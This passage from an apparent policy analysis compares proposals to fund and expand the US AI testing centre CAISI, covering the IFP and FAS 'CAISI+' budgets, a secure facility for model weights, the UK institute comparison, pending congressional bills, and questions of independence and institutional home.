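If Congress does not fund the increase, the plan suggests taking money from NIST's main research account, which it puts at about $1.1 billion, with roughly 70% of that flexible. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million this way would take about 8% of what NIST's laboratories received in 2026, or more than 9% of Trump's 2027 request for them. NIST could technically do this, but its other laboratories would lose the money on top of a 14% cut. If Congress repeated its "up to" wording, it might also object.

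The smaller options are easier but would not last. The Commerce Department has a fund, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, for one-off expenses. Other agencies could buy tests from CAISI or lend it staff, but according to the plan, this would not support even the limited centre. The plan describes the president's budget request for 2028 as the administration's best chance to ask for the full amount.

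### The "CAISI+" plan

The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more ambitious centre called CAISI+. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year.

The set-up cost includes a secure computing facility. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and some use information about nuclear weapons, so a foreign government would have good reasons to break in. The memo proposes that the core of the facility have no connection to outside networks and meet Security Level 5, a standard from the research organisation RAND for resisting attacks by nation-states. Less sensitive tests would run on computers at the Energy Department's laboratories.

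The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough for the facility, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one version of Llama 3.1. At an assumed $50,000 each, 512 processors would cost about $26 million, so most of the set-up money must be for other things, presumably including buildings and security. The memo cites a warning from the consulting firm Gladstone AI that no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough, and says new research would be needed to reach that level.

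The memo argues that CAISI+ would need such a facility to hold a model's weights without an unacceptable risk of theft. That is probably right for the most capable models. Testers can still do a lot on a developer's own computers, as CAISI does now, but usually only what the developer allows. The OpenMined project might allow some tests without either side handing over its secrets.

CAISI+ would also warn the president about emergencies. By law, its director would become the principal adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks. The director could put assessments in the President's Daily Brief, a summary of the most important intelligence, and call emergency meetings of senior national-security officials.

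As an adviser, CAISI+ might have helped with the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak in June, because it could have quickly tried the same requests on other models. It would have been less useful during the Hugging Face break-in, because an adviser can only warn about what someone has noticed and reported.

The law could not easily make a president listen to CAISI's director. A director with the right to call emergency meetings could still lose the job after four days. The Super Intelligence Force has also taken over some of this role since the memo appeared, and its chairman already oversees the intelligence agencies.

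The third main function is research on reliability and security. CAISI+ would do and fund work on keeping models aligned with their intended goals and under human control. The memo compares this to NIST's encryption standards, which companies adopted because they trusted the standards. According to the memo, such research would also help the industry, since more people would use reliable tools and a disaster could set AI back as the Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear power.

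The proposed work is broader than CAISI's current work on attacks, but it would only partly address ordinary mistakes. Research on why models ignore their instructions might help an agency whose AI agent mishandles benefit claims. Neither plan sets aside a specific amount for measuring how often such mistakes happen.

### Why the totals differ

The plans are similar in cost and staffing. The Institute for Progress's $84 million falls within the Federation's range for annual costs, and its 148 specialists are near the top of the Federation's range of 80 to 150 technical staff.

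The Institute for Progress's proposal would cost $84 million a year, or $420 million over five years, while the Federation's CAISI+ would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion over the same period. Most of the identifiable difference comes from the secure facility that the Federation added, along with an emergency service. The Institute budgeted for the tasks CAISI already had, with a small share for computing, and expected departments such as Energy to help with weapons tests.

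If Congress has $84 million to spend, it should probably fund staff first, because a secure facility is of little use without testers. But building the facility takes much longer than hiring, so the government would need to start planning it at about the same time. The Federation makes the same point and suggests using the Department of Energy's classified computers in the meantime.

### How the UK institute compares

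ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. The Federation put the ratio at one-tenth in 2025. The £100 million it lists for the UK was initial funding, not an annual budget.

The Institute for Progress calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to the task as Britain does. But British public spending is roughly a quarter of US federal spending, so an equal share would be about $320 million, unless the calculation uses a much larger figure for British spending on the task. Moreover, a tester's workload depends on how many models it examines and how thoroughly, not on the size of the country's budget.

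Staffing is a better comparison. The UK institute says it employs more than 100 technical staff. Based on the Institute for Progress's cost figures, $15 million would pay for about 33 CAISI employees, including non-technical staff, and $10 million for about 22. The difference in staffing may partly explain why developers credit the British testers with more findings.

### What the bills would change

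If a law authorises $20 million for CAISI, Congress must still pass a separate spending law to provide the money, and it can provide less. Congress could also make CAISI permanent by statute without requiring developers to let it test their models.

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on access to models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | Appears to leave testing voluntary | Passed the House Science Committee in June |
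| S. 3952 | Establish AI standards and evaluation tools | No clear change | In a Senate committee since February |
| EPIC Act | Create a foundation to support NIST with private money | None directly | Reintroduced in this Congress |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Set wider rules for frontier developers | More reporting and disclosure by developers | Under revision |
| American AI Security Act | Require government review before release | Developers must give the NSA access | Introduced in November |

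The House Science Committee passed the first of these bills unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget but did not want the funding question to delay the bill.

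The amended text that the House Science Committee (2026) considered provides for a possible study of whether CAISI should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department and what further authority it should have. Congress would settle CAISI's existence before deciding on its powers. The committee also passed the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act in the same package, according to its *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. Roll Call describes a measure in the package that would have NIST run a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI. The programme could give developers somewhere to report weaknesses but would not require them to do so.

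In February 2026, Senators Todd Young (a Republican), Maria Cantwell (a Democrat) and two others introduced a bill, *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools*. Because it has sponsors from both parties, it should be one of the easier bills to revive in January.

Obernolte has also worked with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a much broader package, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which they published in draft in June. It has a section on CAISI. It would also override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that a bill from the summer would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and that House Republicans hope to pass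 it before 3 January.

That bill appears to be the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan and Obernolte, who wrote it, now disagree about what it should contain. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict. She would also add more incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. CAISI could therefore miss out on the $100 million because of a disagreement about state law. The narrower bill offers much less money, but nobody on the committee opposed it.

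The EPIC Act would let companies and charities help NIST through a non-profit foundation. The Institute for Progress suggests using the foundation for fellowships and joint projects, with Congress still paying for CAISI's core work. This arrangement would help with recruitment but would not give CAISI any new right to examine models.

Only the American AI Security Act would clearly force developers to hand over their models for testing, and the NSA would get access to them. The Commerce Department would write the rules. MeriTalk reports that the reviews would cover serious cyber threats and any help a model could give with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and that developers would have to resubmit a model after substantial changes. CAISI might have a secondary role, because developers would have to satisfy the NSA first and might have little time left for CAISI's voluntary tests.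 The Congressional Research Service lists another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

### Would CAISI duplicate the industry's work?

One objection to expanding CAISI is that it would duplicate existing work, since developers already test their own models and hire outside firms to do more. The Institute for Progress partly accepts this objection. It says the industry is excellent at measuring general abilities, and its proposal assigns few people to that work. The objection is weaker where tests need classified information. Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

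A second test can also be useful because someone other than the developer runs it. ABC News notes that carmakers crash-test their own cars, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also tests them and publishes the results. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so the public benefits much less from its tests. More money would not fix that, but Congress could make the funding conditional on CAISI publishing a summary of each evaluation, leaving out classified details and unfixed weaknesses.

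### Could the companies or the White House control it?

A larger CAISI would hire more people from AI companies, and some would expect to return. The proposed foundation adds the risk that a developer helps fund the centre that tests its models. OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. The software company Workday and a software trade association signed the April letter requesting more funding, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations. The Institute for Progress also signed it, so it was already campaigning for more money when it published its estimate.

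The companies may simply want a competent tester, since a poor one wastes their time and may miss flaws that embarrass them later. Congress can reduce the risk by paying for all testing itself and barring the foundation from accepting money for CAISI from any developer whose models CAISI tests. It could also keep a company's recent employees from working on tests of its models.

The White House may now be the bigger threat to CAISI's independence. ABC News reports that critics fear officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closely with the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both groups could be right. A statute would help if it gave the director a fixed term and required officials to explain any removal to Congress, but a law that only established the centre would not address the risk of interference.

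### Is this a first step to licensing?

Opponents of regulation can reasonably worry that voluntary tests will become compulsory and that the government will then decide which models to allow. The American AI Security Act would move substantially in that direction, because developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

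But keeping CAISI small is a poor way to prevent this. Gottheimer's bill does not need a large CAISI because it gives the job to the NSA, and the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June with CAISI at its present size. Officials who can't judge a fault quickly may well choose the most drastic measure they have, so a tester that could determine within a day whether a jailbreak was serious might make shutdowns less common.

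### Would Energy or the NSA be a better home?

NIST would probably not be the first choice to house a centre that protects copies of frontier models from theft. The Federation says NIST's offices are reportedly "crumbling", and the agency's 2027 budget request includes $4 million for work such as repairing roofs. The Energy Department has classified computers, weapons experts and experience of building a safeguard with Anthropic, and the NSA knows far more about hacking than CAISI does.

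Most of CAISI's work doesn't need to be secret, and moving it into an intelligence agency would make it harder to publish results, write open standards or work with foreign researchers. The NSA also exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, which could conflict with reporting them to developers. The Department of Energy has fewer such conflicts, but it has little expertise in uses such as benefit claims and customer refunds. Any move would also take time, and some of CAISI's remaining staff might leave.

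Dividing the work would make more sense. Energy could host the secure computers and the most sensitive weapons tests, the NSA could handle classified hacking tests, and CAISI could run everything else and remain the developers' main contact. The Federation's plan already relies on Energy's computers for part of this work. Developers would still need the agencies to agree in writing on who may see a model and who tells the company about a fault.
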